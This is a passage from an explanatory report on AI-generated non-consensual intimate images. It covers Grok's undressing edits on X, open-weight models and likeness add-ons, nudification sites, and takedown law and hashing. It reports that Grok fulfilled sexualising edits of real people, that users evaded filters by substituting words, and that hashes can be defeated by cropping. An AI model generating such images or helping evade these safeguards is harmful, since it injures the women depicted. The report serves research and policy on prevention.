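Most of the requests were for incremental edits to an existing photograph. Fontana and colleagues used a language model to sort summaries of the 1,526 conversations into 11 kinds of edit, and many conversations contained several.

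| Kind of edit | Share of abusive conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothes or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
| Visual effects, props or extra people | 25.5% |
| Another pose or viewing angle | 20.2% |
| Another fabric, or more transparent clothing | 14.7% |
| Larger body parts | 10.3% |
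| Altered garments, such as shorter hems or added slits | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| Altered facial features | 5.1% |

Requests to expose more skin, remove clothes, alter garments or change into swimwear tended to occur together, as did requests for costumes, props and transparent fabrics. For a costume, the user typically supplied a picture of the person and one of the outfit, and asked Grok to combine them.

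Swimwear is surprisingly rare in this list, since "bikini" was among the most prominent words in the requests Bouchaud collected in December. X's block may explain this, because Fontana and colleagues counted only requests that Grok fulfilled. A filter that refused most bikini requests would remove them from the data and leave the costumes, open buttons and transparent dresses. Users might equally have stopped asking for bikinis once they learned that Grok refused.

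Most abusive conversations (85.9%) targeted one person, and 80.9% of the people targeted appeared feminine. The model labelled 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. These labels are unreliable, since only 52% of the model's public-role labels were correct in a human check. Fontana and colleagues consider their figure for private individuals conservative because some people in the other categories may also be private. But the model confused private individuals and content creators with each other, so the true figure could also be lower.

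A small group of users accounted for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. The 170 repeat requesters among them produced 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active produced 20.3%, or roughly 34 cases each.

This concentration suggests that suspending accounts could prevent many cases. If X had suspended each user after the first confirmed case, and nobody had returned under another name, 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) would not have happened. The true share may be higher, because the sample included only some of each user's conversations and some apparent first offenders had probably done it before. CIR points out that a paywall makes suspensions harder to evade, because a banned user needs new billing details to return. However, a person would need to confirm each case before X suspended anyone, because a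 detector like this one flags too many lawful requests for automatic suspension.

### Refused requests and the missing baseline

Fontana and colleagues measured the abuse that remained after the restrictions. They could not measure how much abuse the restrictions had stopped, because they kept only conversations in which Grok produced an image, which excluded outright refusals.

The same result could therefore come from a very good filter or a very bad one. Suppose 30 abusive images remain for every 1,000 conversations that contain an image. If the filter's recall is r, users originally made 30 / (1 − r) abusive requests.

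| Recall of the filter | Abusive requests made | Blocked | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 2,970 | 30 |

An earlier sample collected in the same way would help to choose between these possibilities, but none exists. All the data came from after the January restrictions, and Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

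Neither Bouchaud's 53% nor CCDH's 65% can serve as the missing baseline to show that the restrictions cut abuse by about 95%, because the definitions differ. The December and January studies classified finished pictures, so they included invented people and users who had asked for pictures of themselves. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. Their definition would have given a share lower than 53% for the January images, but nobody knows how much lower.

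The total number of images matters as well as the abusive share. At least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's December sample asked for an image, but only 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained one. These figures are not strictly comparable, because one is for requests and the other is for results. Still, the tenfold gap suggests that people were making far fewer images with Grok in public by February. If so, the number of abusive images probably fell by more than the abusive share did.

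### Competing explanations for the fall

The large fall in AI Forensics' samples, from about half to below 10%, does not measure the effect of the block that X announced. AI Forensics took its second sample on 13–14 January, several days after the paywall but before X announced the block or just as it did so. A new filter is still the obvious explanation. X could have switched on filters before telling anyone, which is how AI Forensics interprets the result.

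The paywall could have lowered the share of images showing minimal attire without any filter, by changing who was using Grok. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If only 10% of verified users' December images had shown minimal attire, about 65% of everyone else's would have had to for the overall share to reach 53%. A gap that wide between paying and non-paying users seems unlikely, so the paywall probably doesn't explain the whole fall. AI Forensics could check this by comparing verified users' images from December with those from mid-January.

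The paywall probably did more than the new filters to reduce the number of images. If verified users had carried on at their December rate and everyone else had stopped, Grok would have made 78% fewer images. Reducing the minimal-attire share of the remaining images from 53% to 10% would bring the total fall in minimal-attire images to about 96%. Because the paywall does not distinguish abusive requests from lawful ones, it would also have stopped 78% of the harmless pictures in this illustration.

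AI Forensics and CIR both object to the paywall on other grounds, saying that X turned abuse into a paid feature. Fontana and colleagues cite the same criticism from an audit of 43 incidents, which also found that users got around the safeguards by substituting other words.

Publicity probably encouraged some requests and discouraged others. Musk's posts helped to start the surge, and part of it was a fad that might have passed anyway. By mid-January, users had read that several governments were investigating and that X would treat people who generated illegal content like those who uploaded it. Some may have stopped because they feared being identified, particularly once they had to pay. Britain's offence of creating or requesting an intimate image took effect on 6 February, shortly before Fontana and colleagues began collecting data.

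Grok's app and website are the closest thing to a control group, because the same company ran them and left them out of the January block. If undressing requests had fallen as much there as on X, publicity or fear of prosecution would be a more likely cause than the restrictions, while a fall on X alone would point to the restrictions. Testing this would require samples from the app from both before and after the block, but AI Forensics' 2,000 conversations all come from one of those periods.

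A user whom Grok refused on X could easily try again on its website, where no outsider would see the request, so some of the apparent fall could be a move from public to private use. Even that move would change the harm, because a picture made in private does not automatically appear under the victim's own post, where her followers can see it. The restrictions hindered harassers who wanted to humiliate someone publicly more than users who wanted a file to keep.

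Grok was also not the only source of such pictures on X. Marsh says in the AlgorithmWatch article *Sexualized images on X* that the problem goes much further than Grok, and that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it. A count of Grok's replies misses the pictures that people make with other tools and upload.

Together, X's restrictions very probably reduced the number of sexualised images that Grok posted in public. The fall was large and fast, came within days of the paywall, and is consistent with the retests of bikini requests. It is unknown how much of the fall the filter caused, or how the restrictions affected the total number of images that people made.

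### Whether other hosted generators suffer less abuse

CIR also says that ChatGPT, which filters unsafe prompts, and Google's image generator Nano Banana, which prohibits sexually explicit content, have been "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok. It infers from this that even basic safeguards can work.

That comparison depends much on the word "visibly", because equal rates of abuse in Grok and ChatGPT could look very different from outside. Grok's account publishes its pictures, so CIR could collect over a thousand requests in an hour. ChatGPT normally returns a picture to one user in a private conversation, which outsiders can't sample. If someone makes a fake with ChatGPT and posts it on X, a researcher may be unable to tell where it came from.

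The products also differ in ways other than their filters. Grok's account lets a stranger sexualise a photograph and posts the result under the original post, where other users can see that the request works. A chatbot without a public feed would not spread the idea this way, even if it had no filter. It would be fairer to compare such a chatbot with Grok's own app, which is also private, but the app's rate of abuse is unknown too.

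Direct tests give CIR's claim some support. In the editing benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Google's and OpenAI's systems blocked more than 80% of harmful instructions, although few of those instructions resembled a request to undress a classmate. Results outside the laboratory are less clear. According to IBTimes UK, when WIRED tried Gemini for its June report, Gemini refused one request but eventually produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Such an image may serve a sexual fetish without containing any nudity, so a nudity filter would not block it.

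ChatGPT and Gemini may well produce less intimate-image abuse than Grok did in early January, when it complied with the simplest requests. Measuring the difference would require results from giving every generator the same undressing requests in large numbers, as well as operators' figures on how many such requests they receive and refuse. Nobody has published either.

### The open investigations

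X holds most of the missing information, including how many requests Grok refused each day, who made them and when each filter went live. Regulators can demand such records. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, and whether it submitted a special risk report before deploying Grok's functions, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires such a report for changes that critically affect a platform's risks. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X has produced and found that none mentions Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle treated the outcome of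 the investigation as undecided and argued that vigorously enforcing this existing law might do more than the new EU ban on nudification.

In Britain, Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal case on 12 January. It called the mid-January block "a welcome development" but continued investigating. On 14 October, the case was still open and Ofcom had made no finding on whether X broke the law (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026).

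Ofcom had by then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate-image abuse and CSAM. It set aside the part about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted material. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its illegal-content duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026.

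## Measurements of open-weight models and nudification sites

X could restrict Grok within days because every request passed through xAI's servers. No company has that control over a model people have already downloaded. Nudification sites earn money from the requests a filter would refuse. Researchers have counted the models people share, the images they post and the visitors these sites attract, but they have not counted the images people generate.

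### Why a filter stays on the maker's servers

Hosted generators check requests and results with classifiers, which are separate programs from the model that makes the picture. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers, which is why the downloaded Qwen blocked nothing in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

Limits that a developer builds into the model itself come with the download, but further training can undo them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) point out in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that the developers of the open-weight video generator Wan reported removing all inappropriate content from its training data, yet people can still train it to produce sexual videos.

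Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this further training practical on a home computer. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables that together contain far fewer numbers than W. People can share the correction as a small add-on file. With a correction trained on photographs of a particular woman, the model can reproduce her likeness.

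Stable Diffusion can produce nudity from a plain request but is poor at depicting a specific person. A likeness add-on lets it do so, even if the add-on's maker used only clothed photographs. Newer tools don't need the add-on because they edit or animate a single photograph.

### Likeness models and the ban on Civitai

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined two model-sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai, they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. They also labelled by hand 15,349 versions of the open-weight image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux from both sites. About 2,080 of these were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women.

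Many of these models may never have produced a sexual image. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and say they can't tell from the sites' data how many intimate images people made. One download could lead to thousands of images or none. The "Celebrity" tag is also imprecise, since one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

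Civitai's rule at the time covered only the pictures on its pages, so a model of a real person could stay if its sample images were modest. In spring 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. Ding and colleagues cite a report that users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. That is equivalent to about 15% of the celebrity models in the earlier count.

Many other copies survived elsewhere. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected 1,451 working links to sexual models from 4chan, a forum where most people post anonymously, and from guides its users shared. Almost all the links led to one archive of models that other sites had removed. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once.

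It is less clear whether Civitai's ban moved activity to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found that 4chan users mentioned models and other tools more often in July and August 2025, and suggests that the ban may have been the cause. But its data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show how often users mentioned these tools before it. The posts do suggest that the ban caused some inconvenience. One user complained that people now had to make new celebrity models privately and that models of two particular women were hard to find.

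The ban therefore probably made likeness models harder to get for people who can't train their own. Blocking a model before anyone can download it should work better than deleting it later. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either site that were designed to make photorealistic pictures of children. People may still share such models privately.

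### Requests and images on 4chan

Cui and colleagues made the most detailed count of finished images. They collected 3,661 threads, covering 27 January to 8 March 2026, from a 4chan board where people request sexual pictures, and used software to identify 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos.

| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 15,902 | 8,203 |
| Showing someone who is not a celebrity | 53.5% | 60.3% |
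| Most common source | Stable Diffusion family, 42.4% | Wan, 66.5% |
| Next most common source | Flux, 15.3% | Hunyuan, 7.3% |

All of these generators are open-weight. The shares for images cover only fully synthetic pictures, because the software could not reliably identify which model had altered the clothing in a real photograph.

People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the images and videos, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of this difference is because earlier studies examined sites that mostly offered celebrity models and a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets, whereas this board lets users ask for anyone.

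The 55.8% figure is also uncertain. The software that identified celebrities was right on 88 of 100 test images. If it had the same error rate on the full set and all its errors were in the same direction, the true share could be as low as about 44% or as high as about 68%. The software also didn't check whether the person was real, so an invented woman would count as a non-celebrity.

The requests are better evidence that private individuals are at risk, because requesters typically post a photograph of the person they want undressed. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests, 74.8% of which targeted someone who was not a celebrity.

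Hosting-site bans probably protect people who are not celebrities less than they protect celebrities. SDXL, a member of the Stable Diffusion family, produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but 18.2% of the others. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the many celebrity add-ons available for SDXL. A user who wants a picture of a classmate is more likely to start from one photograph, which requires no likeness model.

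The board depends on people who can make images for those who can't. A requester posts a photograph and describes the image they want, and a maker may post the result in the same thread. Cui and colleagues used face recognition to match requests with results and found that 22.6% of requests were successful. The true rate is probably higher, since the software would miss results with unclear faces.

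Sixty-one makers with usernames posted 20.7% of all the images and videos, and the most active of them posted 780. Requests peaked when that person opened new threads. Some makers accepted only pictures of people the requester knew, and some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which makes it easier for others to find and harass her. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice.

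Medeiros and colleagues found a much lower success rate on another 4chan board. Between 9 June and 21 November 2025, only 62 of 17,702 image requests (0.4%) received a reply with the result. The two rates are not comparable because Medeiros and colleagues counted direct replies, while Cui and colleagues looked for the same face anywhere in the thread. In both studies, most requesters apparently did not get a picture.

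### Nudification sites and their customers

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and nine also advertised pictures of the person in sexual acts. Seven told users during normal use that they needed the person's consent, and three more mentioned consent only in their terms of service. The sites' lowest prices per image ranged from $0.06 to $1.00 and averaged $0.31. The study records what the sites advertised, because the researchers considered it unethical to upload anyone's photograph.

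These sites are connected to open-weight models. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 nudification tools built on openly released models. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined also sold other businesses access to their models, so closing one site may leave its model running under other names.

The largest count of nudification sites is *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. It covers 181 sites, 163 of which appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026. Only two of those 163 verified that users were adults. ISD's earlier count, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, covers fewer sites. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tracks the leading sites in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

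| Who counted | Sites | Period | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, cited by ISD | 34 | September 2023 | Over 24 million visitors |
| ISD, earlier count | 31 | May 2025 | Almost 21 million visits |
| Indicator | 10 | October 2025 | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD, later count | 181 | December 2025 – March 2026 | 40.1 million visitors |

Each count in the table used a different list of sites, so the table doesn't show that the trade doubled. ISD's later list included face-swap tools, clothes changers and general image editors with weak safeguards, and many of their visitors may have wanted something harmless. The ten busiest sites on that list received about 54 million visits a month, more than five times as many as the ten in Indicator's count. The broader definition probably explains much of that gap. Indicator found that traffic to the leading sites on its own list rose only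 4% over six months.

The revenue figures are rougher still. Indicator reviewed 85 sites for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and estimated in July 2025 that the trade might be worth up to $36 million a year. At $0.31 per image, that would buy about 116 million images. The real number of images could be much lower, since $36 million is the top of the estimate, subscribers don't use everything they pay for, and some of the money goes on videos. Free images and bulk discounts would raise it.

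The number of sites also overstates the number of businesses. When ISD looked closely at 28 sites, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses, each apparently run by a single operator. An operator that loses one address may therefore already have another.

### How much abuse comes through each route

No study gives the split between filtered services, nudification sites and locally run models. Researchers have measured each route in different units.

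| Route | What researchers have counted | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General generators with filters | Abusive conversations in samples of Grok's public replies | Private requests, and use of other companies' generators |
| Nudification sites | Visitors, prices and estimated revenue | Images made, and how many lacked consent |
| Models on users' own computers | Downloads of likeness models, and images posted on 4chan | Images that people keep or share privately |

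A rough calculation suggests that a badly filtered general generator can, at least briefly, produce roughly as many images a day as all nudification websites combined. The 116 million images a year would be about 320,000 a day. CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised Grok images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day. Neither total counts only abusive images, and the website total is a guess based on revenue.

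The shares of different models on 4chan can't be used to estimate the overall split between open-weight models and hosted services, because 4chan attracts people who prefer to run their own software. ISD found that links on 4chan tended to lead to open-source software and guides, while users on X tended to turn to commercial sites or Grok. A count on X would therefore show a much larger share for hosted services. Medeiros and colleagues found that even on 4chan, Grok accounted for 12.9% of mentions of models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%.

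The net reduction from filters depends on this split, which may never be known for locally run models because only the user has a record of what the model produced.

### Skilled makers, casual users and displacement

Filters on hosted generators barely affect someone who already has an open-weight model and knows how to adapt it. The 4chan users that Medeiros and colleagues studied strongly preferred open-weight tools. About 90% of their reactions to shared likeness add-ons were positive, and 30% of their reactions to links to commercial nudification products were negative.

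Casual users depend on someone else's service, so they care more about effort and price. Medeiros and colleagues also examined 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI images. They found 3,683 that mentioned a commercial nudification app, and two-thirds of those contained a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits. In October 2025, the most-mentioned app changed its terms to let it end rewards and cancel users' credits. Mentions of the app fell sharply, and most later mentions were complaints about lost credits.

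Some of its users moved to other apps, but nobody counted how many. Switching takes little effort. When people in one Reddit thread complained that an app had disappeared, another user replied with a link to an alternative.

A casual user can also learn to make images. Among 172 makers with usernames on 4chan, 71 had started in another role, and 40 of those had exchanged posts with someone who taught others or shared tools. Medeiros and colleagues suggest discouraging this teaching, since it may create new makers. They don't report how many users had the same contact but never made an image, so their figures don't establish that teaching has this effect. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so most users' histories can't be traced.

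People can also pay someone skilled to make the images. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of sexual AI work on a large freelance marketplace. Of these, 82.8% advertised features that could be used for deepfakes, and some sellers offered to train a custom model. About three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Over half of the offers were aimed at an adult subscription site, so many buyers may have wanted an invented performer or pictures of themselves.

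The closest thing to evidence on what blocked users do next comes from Grok. ISD found more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked for changes to a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. Such posts fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, though thousands of people may have kept trying.

ISD describes these later requests as persistent attempts after Grok had apparently stopped complying. But Fontana and colleagues found that Grok still complied with some requests in those months, so people may have kept asking because it sometimes worked. Those who stopped may have lost interest, or moved to Grok's own app or a nudification site.

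Monthly traffic to nudification sites could help distinguish these possibilities. If many blocked users had moved to those sites, visits should have risen after mid-January, but ISD published only combined figures for the period, so outsiders can't check. A rise could also have another explanation, because people learned from the scandal that such tools existed. News coverage of synthetic intimate images in ISD's sample was 5.6 times as high in January as in December.

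### Search engines and advertising

Other companies can make nudification services harder to find. The ten busiest sites that ISD counted received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
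| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Search engines therefore have far more direct influence than advertisers. The figures probably understate the importance of both, because someone who now types the address may have first found the site through a search or an advertisement.

Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which three obvious search terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to a nudification app within the first 20 results. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general asked the companies behind these search engines to add warnings and steer users away. ISD found that articles recommending nudification tools also ranked highly, so delisting the sites alone would still leave people able to find the tools through search.

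Some people who publish such links have a financial reason to do so. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined had affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed their rates paid 25% to 50% of the revenue from new customers. One prominent service claims that its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, but the network-analysis company Graphika could not verify this figure for its report *Don't Look at This Photograph*.

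Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for these tools. It blocks searches for terms such as "nudify" and has sued one advertiser, according to Marsh. Indicator still found at least 9,156 of these advertisements that had run on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and early December 2025, or roughly 750 a week. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) reports at least 4,431 more in about seven weeks from 4 December, or roughly 650 a week. Both figures are minimum counts that depend on how thoroughly Indicator searched, so the number of advertisements may not have fallen. Some of the later advertisements appeared to lead to scams that produced no nude pictures.

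### App stores and payment firms

App stores have made more visible progress. The apps that the Tech Transparency Project counted had been downloaded 705 million times and earned $117 million, according to Ding and colleagues, though many of them could also be used for other things. In March, after the first removals, ISD could still easily find nudification apps in both Apple's and Google's stores. By June, the same searches no longer returned them. Indicator reported that month that the two companies had removed 43 apps it had flagged.

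Apps that advertise a more general purpose are harder to find and remove. One face-swap app promoted in the Meta advertisements had more than 100,000 downloads from Google's store. Websites and bots inside messaging apps don't need their own store listing, and ISD found at least 36 nudification bots on Telegram. Nobody has measured how many people gave up when an app disappeared and how many switched to a general-purpose app, website or bot.

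Payment firms can make a service harder to buy, but many operators already accept cryptocurrency. In July 2024, 17 of the 20 sites studied by Gibson and colleagues did so, while eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. Four offered discounts of 10–20% for paying in cryptocurrency.

By 2026, the payment options shown on a site could be misleading. ISD found the names or logos of well-known payment firms on many of the 181 sites but did not confirm that those firms served them. Its researchers followed the payment process on 28 sites and found card payments routed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to see what the customer is buying. At least four sites accepted a messaging app's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One site recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts.

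These workarounds add steps, fees or risk, which might deter a teenager who would otherwise pay by card. No study has measured how many customers the sites lose this way. Gibson and colleagues note that researchers once helped stop a spam network by identifying the three banks that processed its profits. Cryptocurrency makes this harder to repeat, but most nudification sites rely on payment gateways, which are companies that accept cryptocurrency on a seller's behalf. A gateway can refuse to serve a site, just as a bank can.

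## Field tests and records of reporting and removal

When no filter, app store or payment firm stops an intimate image, someone has to find it and ask a platform to remove it. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to act on such requests within 48 hours. The best field test of how a platform responds dates from 2024, before that law existed.

### From discovery to appeal

A victim may come across an image while searching for her name, or hear about it from a friend or a stranger. If the abuse continues, she may pay a service to look for new copies, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*.

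She then has to find the right form. In *Reporting Revenge Porn* (2021), De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues examined the reporting routes on 45 platforms, from large social networks to sites devoted to deepfakes. Only 24 let users report a particular picture or video, and only seven of those had a category for this kind of abuse. The longest route took six steps. Some of these forms have changed since, but finding the report button can still be difficult. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) tested social media safety settings with teenagers, whose attempts varied most before they opened the report menu. Instagram and YouTube put that menu behind a three-dot icon, and users elsewhere had to know gestures such as a long press.

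A platform may ask victims for proof of identity. In 2024, X's form for reporting non-consensual nudity required an official ID. An ID shows who the victim is, but someone still has to judge whether a synthetic image depicts her.

Next, a moderator or software reviews the report, often while the image stays online. If the platform agrees that the image breaks its rules, it can delete the post for everyone. Some platforms instead hide it only from the person who reported it. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026), a research group at Harvard, criticises this practice because everyone else can still see the image. The platform may also search for copies. If it rejects the report, the victim can appeal only if the platform has an appeals procedure. US copyright law gives the person who posted the material a formal way to contest a removal, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not.

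### Requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Take It Down Act covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). It does not cover email services or internet access providers. Each covered platform must have a removal process, and it must explain that process clearly, according to FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026).

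A valid request has four parts, which one site lists in its own notice to the public, Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information to find the image, such as its web address;
- a brief good-faith statement that the image appeared without consent; and
- contact details.

The list does not include an official ID. An authorised representative can send the request for the victim. A friend can report the image under the platform's own rules, but without the victim's authorisation that report does not start the 48-hour period.

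The time limit for removal starts when the platform receives a valid request. An incomplete request may delay removal by days if the platform asks for the missing details, or longer if it doesn't reply. The limit also applies separately to each platform, so a victim whose picture is on five sites has to send five requests.

Within the same 48 hours, a platform must remove "known identical copies" of the image. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* that the Act requires reasonable efforts to find these copies but doesn't define "reasonable". The word "identical" may matter more for synthetic images. It clearly covers the same file posted again, but is hard to apply to a new picture of the same woman from the same generator.

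The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties. On 19 May 2026, when enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no removal process. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok, Reddit and X. A platform that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

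The next day, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request the removal of images on their platforms. A removal law is poorly suited to these tools because a site can make a picture for one customer without ever displaying it, which leaves the victim with no web address to report. All 12 companies could add a removal form and continue to make nude images from people's photographs. The letters could still be useful if they lead to penalties for sites that don't reply, but the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act so far.

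### How hashes recognise a copy

Platforms can look for copies by comparing perceptual hashes. One simple method shrinks a picture to a 4 × 4 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a 16-bit hash. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their hashes differ.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
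|---|---|---|
| Original fake | 1100 1100 0110 0110 | – |
| The same picture, recompressed | 1100 1100 1110 0110 | 1 |
| A new fake of the same woman | 0110 1110 0011 1010 | 7 |

Suppose the software counts two pictures as copies if their hashes differ by no more than two bits. It would recognise the recompressed picture, in which one borderline square has become slightly brighter. It would miss the new fake, even though a person would recognise the woman's face, because the hash records only the layout of light and dark areas, which the generator has changed by giving her another pose and background.

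A looser limit would not solve this. If the bits of unrelated pictures are random, a limit of seven would catch the new fake but also match about 40% of all unrelated pairs. Even a limit of two would match about 0.2% of unrelated pairs, so if a platform compared each upload with a list of 1,000 hashes, about 88% of innocent uploads would match at least one.

Real systems avoid this problem with longer hashes. PDQ, a common choice for still images, has 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 of them, and platforms often count a difference of up to 31 as a match. This threshold allows for compression and small edits with few false matches. An abuser can still defeat the system by cropping or altering the picture enough, as Li and colleagues mention in their 2024 paper. The abuser can also generate another picture.

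### Blocking an image before anyone posts it

Matching can begin before the first upload if the victim has the image. Facebook described an early version of this in *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019). People who feared that someone would post an intimate photograph of them could send it to Facebook, which would then keep it off its platforms.

StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, avoids that step. An adult selects a picture on her own phone or computer, and the software calculates its hash there. Only the hash goes to the participating companies, which compare it with what their users post. A separate service, also called Take It Down but unconnected to the Act, does the same for images of people under 18. The FTC's advice to victims, which the Hays Post (2026) reprinted in September, links to StopNCII.

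StopNCII suits someone whose former partner threatens to post photographs that she took herself, since she probably still has them. It is less useful against synthetic images. A girl whose classmate has used AI to turn her yearbook portrait into a fake nude can't hash an image she has never seen. Once the fake surfaces, she can save it and submit its hash, but this protects her only against that picture and only on participating platforms.

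In Britain, Ofcom's draft code for 2026 also covers matching uploads against known intimate images. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had weeks left to introduce safeguards against the spread of such images, including deepfakes. A platform may use measures other than those in Ofcom's codes if they meet its duties under the Online Safety Act. Matching goes further than the American law in that it can block a copy before anyone reports it.

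### Fifty fake nudes on X

Only a field experiment can show how a platform treats reports when it doesn't know it is being tested. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran one on X in 2024. To avoid using a real person's picture, they generated nude images of five invented women, each shown from the waist up with her face visible. They used facial-recognition and reverse-image search tools to check that the faces didn't resemble real people.

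They then opened ten accounts and had each one post all five pictures, for a total of 50 posts. All the posts carried the same three pornographic hashtags. Five more accounts posed as the women and reported the pictures by one of two routes:

- For 25 posts, the woman used X's form for non-consensual nudity and wrote that the photo showed her and that she had not agreed to its posting.
- For the other 25, she used X's copyright form and wrote that she owned the photo and had not agreed to its posting.

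X removed all 25 pictures that the women had reported for copyright infringement. The fastest removal took about 13 hours, the average was 20.3 hours, and every picture was gone within 25 hours. X removed none of the 25 they had reported as non-consensual nudity and sent no reply during the three weeks of observation.

X also temporarily suspended all five accounts that posted the images in the copyright group and took no action against the other five. Its policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity, including sexual deepfakes.

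The 25 reports on each side were less independent than they seem, because X handled the copyright reports in batches and removed each woman's pictures within minutes of each other. The experiment could therefore amount to five decisions on each side. Even then, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the reporting route made no difference and X acted on five of the ten batches, the probability that all five would be copyright batches is 1 in 252.

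The reason the routes differed is less clear. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the law, since a US statute obliged X to act on copyright notices and nothing obliged it to follow its own nudity policy. But the forms also differed. The nudity form required an official ID, which an invented woman doesn't have, while the copyright form required a street address and a link to the original picture. The copyright message was longer too, and in a pretest a short one had not led to removal, though X did ask for more information. X also allowed consensual pornography, so a reviewer who saw the hashtags might have assumed that the pictures were permitted. These explanations don't excuse three weeks of silence, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the forms.

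Another pretest is relevant to the duty to find copies. When the same picture appeared in two posts, reporting one did not lead X to remove the other, even when the same account had posted both.

The experiment's results apply to X in 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat done since the Act took effect. Fontana and colleagues still cited it in November 2026 as evidence that reports of this kind fail. A repeat would be valuable because federal law now backs the nudity route too. If X ignored valid requests from 25 real women, and each ignored request counted as one violation, the penalty could reach about $1.3 million.

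The lead author expects the law to help. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, a University of Michigan article (Hindi, 2026), she says, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." She adds that fast mandatory removal may also take down other material, and that survivors will still have to search for and report the images.

### The same law on smaller sites

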